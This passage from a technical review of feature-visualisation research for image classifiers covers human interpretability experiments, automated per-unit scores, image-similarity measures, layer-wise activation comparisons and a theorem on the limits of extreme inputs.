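Critics had also suspected that published pictures look clear because researchers choose the clearest filters. To check this, the first experiment included nine filters picked for their clear pictures, mostly from Olah and colleagues' selection, alongside 36 random ones. People did slightly better on the chosen filters. The difference was not significant for either kind of reference image alone, but pooling the two gave a small effect (p = 0.035). With only nine chosen filters, the experiment could easily have missed a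 moderate difference.

Individual filters differed more than these groups did. The easy ones responded to clear object parts or shapes, such as dogs rather than people. Four of ten participants were right about the filter that was hardest to judge from optimised images, but nine of ten were right about the same filter when they saw photographs. For another filter, four were right from photographs and nine from optimised images. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the filter responds to no clear pattern.

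Ten answers per filter is a small sample. If every filter had a true success rate of 82%, about four of the 45 would still have six or fewer correct answers by chance. Each filter would have only about a 0.4% chance of scoring four, so the hardest filters probably were harder than average.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

A participant can pass the first test without knowing which part of a picture activates the filter. For example, someone who mistakes a dog-ear filter for a grass filter will still choose a picture of a dog on a lawn over one of a city street.

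Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a harder test. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a GoogLeNet filter and covered part of each with a 90 by 90 pixel square of uniform colour. They placed one square where it lowered the activation most and the other where the activation stayed highest. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation. In the dog example, a person who thinks the filter detects grass would choose wrongly if one square hid the ears and the other hid the lawn.

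Fifty online participants saw each of five kinds of reference:

| References | Correct |
|---|---|
| Nine optimised images | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% to 67% |
| None | 60% |

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of interpretability research, defines an explanation's usefulness as accuracy with it minus accuracy without it. By that measure, the optimised images scored 7 points here, compared with about 30 in Borowski and colleagues' first experiment.

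Even those 7 points overstate what the pictures added. Always choosing the copy whose square hides the less varied region, such as plain sky, scores 63% without any references. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object most visible also scores 63%. The best references beat these rules by only about 4 points.

The photographs' lead also disappeared. This fits the idea that part of their advantage in the first test came from overall resemblance between photographs, which doesn't help when both queries are copies of the same photograph. Carelessness among the online participants is unlikely to explain the result. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the original test online with some of its filters, photographs again helped more. The two lead researchers also took the new test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants.

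The square is imprecise, though, because it covers about a sixth of a 224 by 224 image and can hide an ear together with half the head. People tended to do better when the two squares differed more in their effect on the activation, so some of the errors may come from trials in which both squares hid part of the pattern, or neither did.

Scores again varied a lot between filters. One early filter scored clearly below chance, which suggests that its pictures misled people. A late filter with a yellow and black pattern was easy.

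### Nine networks

Both tests used GoogLeNet, a network from 2014. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the forced-choice test on nine networks to find out whether larger networks or more training data make individual units easier to understand. A unit here is either a filter, with its activations averaged over positions, or one output of a transformer's feedforward layers.

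The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had learned from about a million ImageNet photographs and others from 400 million captioned images. More than 1,900 online participants gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units. About 76,000 responses passed the quality checks, which removed people who rushed, failed obvious trials or took part twice.

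Participants were right about 80% of the time with photographs, whichever network the units came from. No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and participants did slightly worse on the newest designs. Photographs helped participants more than optimised images did in every network where the researchers compared the two. The researchers did not make optimised images for the two vision transformers because they found no method they could justify.

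A robustly trained ResNet-50 gave clearly better results with optimised images than the ordinary version, and significantly outperformed every other network except GoogLeNet. This indirectly supports Reinbold's proposal to use robust training with Grad-IFV, although robust training may help people interpret pictures for different reasons than it helps a method that solves for a zero gradient.

The finding that scale doesn't help applies only to large differences between networks. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a gap of 10 percentage points, which they considered the smallest of practical importance. The main comparison used 84 units per network, so it could easily have missed smaller differences.

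Depth had no substantial effect in most of the networks, but in the two trained on captioned images, later layers were easier to understand than earlier ones. The trends were much weaker when the same two designs were trained on ImageNet alone, so the training data seem to affect which layers people can understand.

Zimmermann and colleagues also looked for properties of the activations that would identify the easy units. Local contrast in the activation map correlated only weakly with human scores, between −0.24 and 0.14 depending on the network. They had tested it because a pattern might be easier to spot when the filter responds strongly in one place and weakly around it. They also tested sparseness, because a filter that rarely fires might respond to something specific. They measured it as the share of zeros within activation maps, and separately as the share of images for which the whole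 map is zero. Neither measure had a meaningful relationship with the scores, so these simple statistics don't identify the units whose pictures can be trusted.

With optimised images, people's confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right. Their confident answers were more often correct for two networks at most, compared with almost all the networks when they saw photographs.

Finally, the researchers made the queries less extreme for two networks, an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained on captioned images. The reference images stayed the same, but the strongly activating query now came from the 99th percentile instead of the very top. Such a photograph still activates the unit more than 99% of the training set does, but over 10,000 others activate it more strongly. Scores dropped sharply with photographic references and fell close to chance with optimised ones.

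One could object that the less extreme queries contain a different pattern from the references. The researchers found that the activations of 15 GoogLeNet units formed a single smooth peak, which they took as evidence against separate kinds of behaviour. This evidence is weak, because a filter that responds to both human and lion faces could also produce a smooth distribution. Either way, someone who had seen only the optimised images couldn't predict much about these moderately strong responses.

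### A program in place of the participants

The nine-network experiment with human participants cost about $12,000, and testing every unit in GoogLeNet alone would cost about $25,000. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the participants with a program that takes the same test. The program's result is called the machine interpretability score.

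The program uses DreamSim to measure how alike two images look. DreamSim passes each image through several pretrained vision networks, joins their outputs into one vector per image, and takes the cosine similarity of the two vectors. The networks were fine-tuned on people's judgements of which images look alike.

For each unit, the procedure is:

1. Rank the training photographs by activation and build 20 trials, each with nine strong references, nine weak references, and one query of each kind.
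2. For each query, compute its average similarity to the strong references and subtract its average similarity to the weak ones.
3. Subtract the weak query's result from the strong query's result.
4. Convert the difference into a probability of choosing correctly.
5. Average the probabilities over the 20 trials.

Suppose the strong query has an average similarity of 0.55 to the strong references and 0.25 to the weak ones, a difference of 0.30. The weak query's averages are 0.30 and 0.35, a difference of −0.05. Subtracting the second difference from the first gives 0.35. If the result were 0, the similarities would favor neither query, and the probability would be 0.5.

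The conversion uses the sigmoid function:

```
p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α · difference))
```

The constant α sets how quickly confidence rises with the difference. Zimmermann and colleagues fitted it to human results for 5% of the tested units and report a value of 0.16. That value can't be right for the formula as printed. Each similarity lies between −1 and 1, so the difference can't exceed 4 and p can't exceed 0.65, yet they report scores of 0.99. The program presumably divides by 0.16 instead of multiplying, which would give 0.90 in the example.

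### How well the program matches people

The machine scores correlate with the human results from the nine-network experiment at 0.98 for the average scores of whole networks and 0.80 for single units. The human scores contain some noise because each unit has about 30 answers. In a simulation of that noise, the highest achievable correlation for single units was about 0.82.

A stronger check used units that nobody had tested. For GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, the researchers picked the 42 units with the highest machine scores and the 42 with the lowest, then had 236 people take the forced-choice test on them. People found the high-scoring units easier than random ones and the low-scoring units harder. The correlation between human and machine scores was 0.85. Choosing units from the extremes helped raise it.

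Most of this evidence comes from tests with photographs as references. When the researchers used optimised images instead, the correlation for network averages was still 0.95, but they give no figure for single units. The score is therefore well tested as a measure of how easily people can understand a unit from photographs, but less tested as a measure of how good an optimised picture is.

The score also can't show which part of a picture drives the filter. If a filter's top photographs all show dogs on lawns, the strong query will look like the strong references, and the score will be high whether the filter responds to the dogs' ears or to the grass. An untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance, and its top images suggested that many of its units depended on colour. A high score means only that the photographs at the top of the ranking look alike and differ from those at the bottom.

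### What 70 million units add on depth

The program takes less than an hour per network on one graphics card, so Zimmermann and colleagues could score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. They left out units with a constant output, such as dead filters. In 22 of the networks, more than 5% of the units had a constant output.

Average scores for each network ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. Networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to score lower (correlation about −0.5). The nine-network experiment could hardly have detected this trend, because the full range of averages is only slightly wider than the smallest gap it was designed to find.

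Averaged over all the networks, scores start high in the early layers, fall over the first fifth of the depth, then rise steadily until they drop again in the last tenth. For convolutional and linear (fully connected) layers, the correlation between depth and score was 0.85. The researchers calculated it from the averages of 30 depth groups. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual layers, so a trend that is clear in the averages can still predict a single layer's score poorly. This would explain why the human test found no substantial trend in most networks.

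The type of layer mattered a little. Linear layers scored highest, followed by convolutional layers and then two kinds of normalisation layer, which rescale activations. Wider convolutional and linear layers also scored higher. A popular explanation is that when a layer has few units, each one has to respond to several unrelated patterns. But layers often get wider with depth, and the analysis doesn't separate the effect of width from that of depth.

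For k = 0, Grad-IFV got worse at recovering an objective as Reinbold and Westermann added filters from the same layer. If the preceding results had carried over to Grad-IFV, wide layers would have been the easiest. Filters in a wide layer may be easier to understand individually, but the layer may also give Grad-IFV more ways to make the gradients cancel.

In a ResNet-50 that the researchers trained themselves, the average score jumped to about 0.93 after one pass through the data, mostly because of the later layers. It then declined over the remaining 99 passes while accuracy improved. They hypothesise that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones that people find harder to recognise. They found examples of this among the units whose scores fell most.

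### Learned image distances

DreamSim is one of several measures that compare images by the activations they produce in a pretrained network. Measures that use later layers can be less sensitive than SSIM to small shifts in a texture, because those layers respond to whole patterns.

LPIPS is an earlier member of the family. Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, give its formula, which amounts to the following:

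1. Run both images through a network such as AlexNet and keep the activations from several layers.
2. At each position in a layer, scale the list of channel activations to length 1.
3. Subtract one image's list from the other's, multiply each channel's difference by a weight, and add up the squares.
4. Average over the positions in each layer, then add up the layers.

The channel weights come from training on people's similarity judgements. Suppose one position has two channels, with activations of (3, 4) for the first image and (4, 3) for the second. Scaling each pair to unit length gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), so with both weights equal to 1 the distance is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If training had set the second weight to 0.5, which multiplies the difference before squaring, the distance would be 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. Doubling all the activations for one image doesn't change the distance,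 because the scaling removes overall strength.

The choice of measure matters a good deal for individual units. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated their comparison with LPIPS and with DISTS, another learned measure:

| Similarity measure | Correlation with people, whole networks | Correlation with people, single units |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.98 | about 0.5 |
| DISTS | 0.99 | 0.7 |
| DreamSim | 0.98 | 0.8 |

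A measure that ranks networks almost perfectly can still be unreliable for a single filter, because averaging over dozens of units hides most of its errors.

One can also compare a picture with a collection of real images. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the picture's features are from the collection's average, relative to how much each feature normally varies. Take two uncorrelated features with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, and a picture that is 0.5 away from the average in both. It is 0.5 standard deviations from the average on the first feature and 5 on the second, so its distance is √(0.25 + 25), or about 5. The full formula also accounts for correlations between features. FID, which Fel and colleagues used to evaluate MACO, compares two sets of images rather than one image with a set.

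### The pathology study

Gustav and colleagues tested these measures on medical images, where experts could judge the pictures. They made optimised images for the class outputs of a vision transformer that classifies stained tissue. Four pathologists then labelled real and optimised images. Because there was no right answer for what an optimised image should look like, the researchers measured how much the pathologists agreed with one another.

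Pathologists' agreement on nine types of colorectal tissue, measured by Fleiss' kappa, fell from 0.75 on real images to 0.31 on optimised ones. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If all nine labels were equally common, two pathologists would give the same label to about 78% of the real images and 39% of the optimised ones.

The researchers also made images by feature inversion. To do this, they grouped similar activations from a middle layer, averaged each group, and searched for an image that reproduced the average. Kappa for these images was 0.58 for tissue types and 0.82 for broad groups of cancers, but only 0.11 for closely related cancers. Pathologists also agreed less about real images of the closely related cancers, so part of the difficulty comes from the diseases themselves.

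Researchers could evaluate such images much more cheaply if a learned distance could replace the pathologists. Gustav and colleagues computed LPIPS, DreamSim and Mahalanobis distances from the generated images to real images of each class, but all three had limited agreement with the pathologists. A measure based on how much the activations contributed to each class output agreed with them more closely, at least on the simpler tasks.

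The result doesn't rule out learned distances for tissue. The researchers used DreamSim without fine-tuning it on pathology, and when they computed LPIPS with pathology networks, they set all the weights to 1 instead of training them. The study covers a transformer's class outputs and layer activations, so its results may not apply to single convolutional filters.

Agreement among experts is an imperfect measure of whether a recovered picture is accurate. Four pathologists could agree that an image shows muscle even though the class output responds mainly to the colour of the stain. They could also disagree about an image that accurately shows what the network uses, if the network relies on something they have never learned to look for.

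### Realism and fidelity

A picture is realistic if it looks like a photograph, and faithful if it shows what the filter responds to. One way to check whether a score measures realism or faithfulness is to recompute it for the same picture after replacing the network under study with another. If the score can't change, it doesn't measure faithfulness.

| Score | Can change with the network under study? | What a good score shows |
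|---|---|---|
| Activation | yes | the picture drives the filter |
| Forced-choice test | yes | the picture helps people predict responses to photographs |
| Covered-patch test | yes | the picture helps people find the part that matters |
| Machine interpretability score | yes | the references look like other images that drive the filter |
| FID or Mahalanobis distance to real images | usually no | the picture resembles real images |
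| LPIPS or DreamSim distance to real images | usually no | the picture looks like particular real images |
| Ratings of clarity, as in VITAL's user study | no | people find the picture clear |

Researchers sometimes compute the distance with the network under study. Gustav and colleagues did this in part, because UNI, one of the networks that supplied their features, was also the core of their classifier. In that case, a small distance shows that the network represents the picture much as it represents real tissue, but it doesn't show which part of the picture raises the class output.

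DreamSim appears in two rows because what it measures depends on the images it compares. In the machine interpretability score, the activations of the unit under study determine which photographs are references and which are queries. When the comparison is with photographs of a named class, the unit's activations don't affect which photographs are used. Any sharp photograph of a bell pepper will therefore score well, even if the "bell pepper" output responds only to glossy green surfaces.

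The forced-choice test doesn't measure fidelity alone either, because the score also depends on whether people can interpret the picture. A noisy image could accurately show what activates a filter and still be useless to a participant.

Images with a better FID can also drive the target output less strongly. In Fel and colleagues' tests of MACO, the settings with the best FID produced images that drove the target output less than half as strongly as the alternative.

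## Whether the recovered pattern holds for natural images

An optimised image can activate an output as strongly as a photograph does, but through a different combination of features. Suppose a "cat" output adds up the activations of a fur detector and an ear detector. A photograph of a cat gives 3 for each, so the output is 6. An image covered in fur, with no ears, could give 6 and 0, for the same output. Someone who saw only the optimised image would conclude that the network recognises cats by their fur, although ears contribute just as much in photographs.

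### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, looked for differences of this kind in GoogLeNet. They used images optimised for the class outputs, because the class label shows which photographs each output should respond to. Their test, here called the path test, works as follows:

1. Pick ten classes at random, make ten optimised images for each with Olah and colleagues' method, and collect photographs that the network classifies correctly.
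2. Run all the images through the network and record the activations in each layer.
3. In each layer, compute the rank correlation between the activations for two images.
4. Average the correlations separately for three kinds of pair: two photographs of the same class, two photographs of different classes, and a photograph with an optimised image for its class.
5. Rescale the last average so that 0 is the value for different classes and 1 is the value for the same class.

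Rank correlation compares only the order of the activations, from weakest to strongest. If an image doubled every activation, its activations would still correlate perfectly with the original ones, so optimised images don't score badly just because they activate filters more strongly than photographs do.

Suppose photographs of the same class correlate at 0.30 in some layer and photographs of different classes at 0.20. If optimised images correlate at 0.21 with photographs of their class, their rescaled score is (0.21 − 0.20)/(0.30 − 0.20) = 0.1.

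The scores stayed near 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers, meaning that an optimised image resembled photographs of its own class about as little as photographs of unrelated classes did. The scores rose in the last third. Cosine similarity and ordinary correlation gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues compared only a sample of the possible pairs, because comparing them all in the network's 138 layers and sub-layers would have taken about 1,800 years.

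### How much the low scores prove

A low score isn't much of a problem in the earliest layers. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good visualisation could have different edges and colours from a photograph. They are more concerned about low scores in the middle layers, whose filters Olah and colleagues described as responding to things like object parts. If a visualisation of a class shares parts with photographs of that class, it should score above 0 in those layers.

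A score somewhat below 1 could be a good sign. Photographs of a fish often share water as well as fins, so they activate water detectors too. An optimised image that showed only the fins would be less similar to the photographs because it lacked water, but it should leave out the water if the output doesn't depend on it. This can't easily explain scores near 0, because the fins alone should still produce some similarity.

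A reviewer suggested that optimised images might score badly only because they look unlike the training photographs. Geirhos and colleagues checked this with two other collections: ImageNet-V2, which has the same classes but is harder for standard networks, and NINCO, which contains only classes missing from ImageNet. Photographs of the same class in these collections still resembled one another much more than optimised images resembled photographs of their class, except in the last few layers.

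This control is weaker than it seems because it compares unfamiliar photographs with one another. It doesn't show how an unusual picture of a class compares with ordinary photographs of that class. Comparing drawings of cats with photographs of cats would be closer to the original test. If the drawings also scored near 0 in the middle layers, the optimised images' low scores would be less reason to distrust those images in particular.

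The rise in the last third is weak evidence that the images are processed normally. The search changes the image until its class output is high, so activations in the layers just before that output have to become somewhat similar to those a photograph of the class produces. In the cat example, the two images produce identical outputs even though their activations differ one layer earlier.

A high score in every layer wouldn't prove that a picture is right, either. Geirhos and colleagues point out that if a network has seen cows only on grass, a realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the test even for a unit that responds only to the grass. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), which makes a similar layer-by-layer comparison for heatmaps of important image regions, also cautions that activation measurements alone don't isolate a cause. It therefore adds a separate intervention to check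 what the network depends on.

The published result covers only class outputs, in one network and with one visualisation method. Hidden filters have no labels, but one could replace the class photographs with those that most strongly activate the filter. Because a mid-network filter has fewer layers before it than a class output does, its optimised images might follow natural paths more closely.

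### Newer methods

Geirhos and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new visualisation method run the path test on it. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) did so, using ordinary correlation. The method starts from a photograph instead of noise and maximises

```
activation of the target − λ · |hidden activations of the image − hidden activations of the photograph|
```

The second term keeps the image close to the photograph in one of the network's early layers, and λ sets how strongly. With a well-chosen λ, the optimised images resembled photographs of the target class even more than those photographs resembled one another. With λ = 0, the similarity fell towards the low level of ordinary optimised images, so starting from a photograph isn't enough to keep it high.

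A score can exceed 1 because an image that exaggerates what the class has in common can score higher than a real photograph. For example, if each photograph's activations are the sum of a part common to the class and an unrelated part with the same variance, two photographs correlate at 0.5, while the common part alone correlates with each photograph at 0.71.

The method scores well partly because it directly penalises departures from a photograph's activations. The resulting images can also mislead. In one example, the method drew school bus features onto a photograph of an iguana, although the photograph inhibited the "school bus" output. *Feature Accentuation* deals with this by hiding the parts of the image that contribute little to the target, judged against many other photographs.

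Görgün and colleagues don't report the path test in their main evaluation of VITAL, but they do compare activations in one layer, the last before the class outputs. In a two-dimensional map of that layer's activations for five dog breeds, VITAL's images fell in the middle of the photographs of the right breed. Images made with the Fourier method all fell at a single point, far from any photographs. But the path test is easiest to pass in late layers like this one.

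VITAL would probably do better than older methods in the middle layers too, though its loss doesn't guarantee it. The loss compares sorted activations, so a channel with activations of 5, 1 and 3 at three positions matches a reference with 1, 3 and 5 perfectly, even though their rank correlation is −0.5. Across a whole layer, agreement about which channels are active would raise the correlation, but the size of the increase would have to be measured.

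*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) also compares optimised and natural images, but only by their activation of the target unit, without following them through the layers. It searches for varied images that keep the unit active, and most of them activated it as strongly as the top 0.1% of natural images. This comparison would not distinguish the two cat images in the opening example.

*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) optimised an image for the face area in a model that predicts brain responses. The predicted response to this image was about four times as high as the response to a photograph of a face. According to the paper, this doesn't mean the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense.

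*Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) reports the closest 2026 experiment to the path test. The experiment makes sparse changes to a white canvas until an image encoder represents it much like a chosen target, then gradually blends the result into a real photograph of the target. Similarity to the target often dropped sharply before recovering, which the paper presents as evidence of two separate routes to the same representation. A drop alone is ambiguous, since blending two very different photographs of the same object could also cause one.

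### What the extremes leave open

Geirhos and colleagues prove that even if a visualisation method found the inputs that give a unit its highest and lowest possible activations, those inputs generally wouldn't determine how the unit responds to other inputs.

It takes only two simple functions to see why. Let the input be the contrast of a stripe, from 0 to 1:

```
       Unit A                       Unit B

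1.00 |         * * * * *     1.00 |                 *
0.75 |       *               0.75 |               *
0.50 |     *                 0.50 |             *
0.25 |   *                   0.25 |           *
0.00 | *                     0.00 | * * * * *
       0      0.5      1            0      0.5      1
```

Both units give 0 for a blank image and 1 for a stripe at full contrast, so a visualisation could show the same two pictures for both. At half contrast, unit A gives 1 and unit B gives 0. (The flat stretches mean that each unit has some ties for its highest or lowest value, but a slight slope would remove them and barely change the gap.)

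Someone who has only the two extremes must make the same prediction for both units. Predicting 0.5 at half contrast gives an error of 0.5 for each, and any other prediction gives a larger error for one of them. The theorem generalises this to any unit and any rule that predicts activations from the extremes. Some other unit has the same extremes, and the rule's prediction for that unit is off by at least half the range on some input. Always guessing the midpoint guarantees an error of at most half the range, so looking at the pictures doesn't improve the guarantee.

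A simple network can compute such functions. With x as the contrast, unit B is 2·max(0, x − 0.5), which takes one rectified unit, and unit A is 2x − 2·max(0, x − 0.5). A large enough network can compute any function made of straight pieces, so knowing that the function comes from a neural network doesn't rule any of them out.

The extremes are sufficient only under much stronger assumptions:

| What we know about the function | Can we predict its value? | Can we tell which extreme the value is closer to? |
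|---|---|---|
| It is constant | yes | yes |
| It is a straight line with one input | yes | yes |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | not in general | only if the limit is small |
| It is linear (plus a constant) with several inputs | no | no |
| It is convex, always rising or always falling, or made of straight pieces | no | no |
| It comes from a neural network, trained or not | no | no |
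| Nothing | no | no |

The slope limit restricts how the activation can vary between its extremes. In the stripe example, a limit of 2 allows both units, a limit of 1.2 keeps the activation at half contrast between 0.4 and 0.6, and a limit of 1 allows only the straight line. Geirhos and colleagues note that robustly trained networks tend to have lower limits, which fits with people's better results on such a network in the forced-choice test.

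It may be surprising that the answer is no even for a linear filter. Take two filters that each cover a left pixel L and a right pixel R, both between 0 and 1:

```
edge filter:         R − L
brightness filter:   1.8 R − 0.2 L − 0.8
```

The edge filter and the other filter both give their highest value, 1, when the left pixel is black and the right one is white, and their lowest, −1, when the pixels are swapped. But a uniformly white patch gives 0 for the edge filter and 0.8 for the other, which mostly detects brightness on the right.

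The ambiguity arises because brightness is limited, so the best patch makes every pixel black or white, however small its weight. If the image is instead rescaled to a fixed length, as in Erhan and colleagues' search, the best patch is proportional to the weights. It is (−0.71, 0.71) for the edge filter and (−0.11, 0.99) for the brightness filter, which distinguishes the two. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that unbounded inputs or a suitable penalty could make linear functions predictable, but this doesn't apply to deeper filters, which aren't linear.

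Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether simpler units are easier for people to interpret. For 84 GoogLeNet units, they started from strongly activating photographs and measured how much the gradient turned between steps of the search. Units whose gradient turned less at the start were easier to interpret (correlation −0.36). The correlation weakened when they included all 512 steps, and another measure of straightness had no relationship with people's scores (0.02). They call the evidence preliminary, which seems right because the result depends so much on the measure.

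The theorem concerns networks that nobody has tampered with. Anyone who can edit a network can alter it so that its visualisations show something unrelated to how it processes photographs.

### Worst cases and ordinary use

A method can be useful without a guarantee that covers every input, as long as it is right often enough. In the stripe example, knowing the activations at the extremes improves the typical prediction but not the worst one. Suppose all contrasts are equally likely and someone predicts that the activation equals the contrast, which is the straight line between the extremes. The largest error is 0.5 for both units, no better than always guessing 0.5, but the average error is 0.25, compared with 0.375 for the constant guess.

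How useful optimised images are in practice therefore depends on which functions training tends to produce. Geirhos and colleagues argue that their counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn, but they leave open how often networks learn them. Answering that would require a much better understanding of training than anyone has.

People score above chance in forced-choice tests, which is some evidence that trained filters are often predictable. The theorem allows for this, because a person's way of reading the pictures can happen to suit a particular filter. Geirhos and colleagues respond that the same person would be wrong about some other filter with the same pictures, and could not tell which kind of filter they were looking at. But that other filter may not exist in any trained network, so the response matters most when a mistake about a single filter would have serious consequences.

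The forced-choice test is also a favourable case, because it uses extreme photographs. With less extreme ones, people who had seen optimised images did hardly better than chance. One would expect this from the theorem, since the extremes give the least information about what lies between them.

Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that feature visualisation alone would never give a completely satisfactory understanding, and they checked their guesses against photographs. They pointed out that optimising an image usually produces one example that activates a filter extremely strongly, while a collection of photographs also shows what activates it weakly and moderately.

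Photographs from the whole range of activations help with the problem in the theorem because they supply some of the missing intermediate cases. For example, a stripe at half contrast would distinguish unit A from unit B. The top nine photographs alone don't help in the same way, because two functions can share their top nine inputs and differ everywhere else. Geirhos and colleagues also recommend combining optimised images with photographs, and using the optimised images to form hypotheses about a filter, not to confirm them.

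### Checking a proposed pattern on new images

To confirm an idea, one can make new images that contain the proposed pattern and see whether the filter responds. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, automated this for units in the last layer before the class outputs. In a ResNet, each of these units is the average of one channel over all positions. Their method has three stages:

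1. **Select.** Run a large set of photographs through the network. Keep a unit only if its 99th-percentile activation is more than ten times its median, which suggests a clear preference. Take its 20 most activating photographs.
2. **Hypothesise.** Crop each photograph to the area that activates the unit most, and group similar crops. Use CLIP to find the two phrases from a fixed list that best match each group.
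3. **Verify.** Have an image generator draw each phrase several times, and measure how often the drawings activate the unit strongly.

The measure in the last stage is the activation rate:

```
activation rate = (generated images with activation above T) / (all generated images)
```

T is the activation that only 1% of the original photographs exceed, so random photographs have an activation rate of about 0.01. For one unit in a ResNet-18, the method produced two descriptions, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The activation rate was 0.26 for the beards and 0.98 for the coat. This is good evidence for the coat, and it shows why a plausible description of the top photographs needs checking.

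Grouping the crops before describing them allows for units that respond to several patterns. A unit that responds to both faces and cars would get a separate phrase for each, with its own activation rate.

Ji and colleagues compared their method with CLIP-Dissect, an earlier program that also uses CLIP to match units with words. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the average rates were:

| Method | Average activation rate |
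|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 57.9% |
| New method without the last stage | 72.9% |
| Full method | 86.3% |

The full method's figure is about 1.5 times CLIP-Dissect's, but much of the gap comes from the calculation, which discards every phrase whose rate is below the initial average and then averages the rest. If four phrases had rates of 90%, 80%, 30% and 20%, the average would be 55%. Discarding the last two would raise it to 85% without improving any description.

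The 72.9% is therefore a fairer comparison, and it is still 15 points above CLIP-Dissect. It may still overstate the method's performance, because the first stage removes units without a clear preference. Discarding bad descriptions is useful, but readers should know how many units end up without a description.

The generator also affects the results. The full method averaged 75.5% for a ResNet-18 trained on satellite images, compared with 84.4% for one trained on ordinary scenes. The generator's drawings differed from the aerial photographs in viewpoint and texture, so a low rate for the satellite model could mean that the phrase was right but the drawing was wrong.

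A high activation rate shows that images generated from the phrase are enough to activate the unit, but it doesn't show which part of them matters. A generator asked for a curly coat will usually draw the whole animal, so the unit might be responding to the face. The rate also doesn't show what else activates the unit. Covering the coat in some of the generated images would address the first problem, and looking for photographs that activate the unit but contain no curly coat would address the second.

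Ji and colleagues get their phrases from photographs, so their results don't measure the value of optimised images. The last stage of their method could measure it with little change. Someone would describe a filter's optimised image in words, generate new pictures from that description, and compare the filter's activation rate on them with its rate on pictures generated from a description based on photographs.
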